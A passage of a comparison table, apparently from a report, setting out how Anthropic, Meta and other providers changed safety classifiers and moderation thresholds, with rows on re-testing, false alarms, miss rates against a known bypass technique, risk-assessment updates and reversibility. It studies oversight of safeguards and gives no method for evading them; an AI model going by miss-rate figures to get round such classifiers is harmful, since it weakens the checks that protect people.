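| Who re-tested it? | Anthropic and CAISI | Anthropic. Outside experts commented on the changes, but no outside test is reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| False alarms | More, without a figure | About 85% fewer biology fallbacks | Not reported by Meta. The Board found that mistakes became more likely | About 50% fewer mistakes in the United States |
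| Misses | Under 1% for one known technique | Not reported | Not reported | Prevalence published each quarter, with small rises at first |
| Was the risk assessment updated? | No entry in the system card by 22 July. The August Risk Report covers the first two weeks | Too late for the August Risk Report. The September system card gives a new risk judgement but lists no section on testing the biology classifier | Not reported | Not reported, which the Board criticised |
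| Can it be reversed? | Anthropic planned to keep refining the classifier | Presumably. Anthropic can re-examine conversations for 30 days | Yes, but the "temporary" thresholds were still in force on 11 December | Yes in principle, but Meta named no result that would make it go back |
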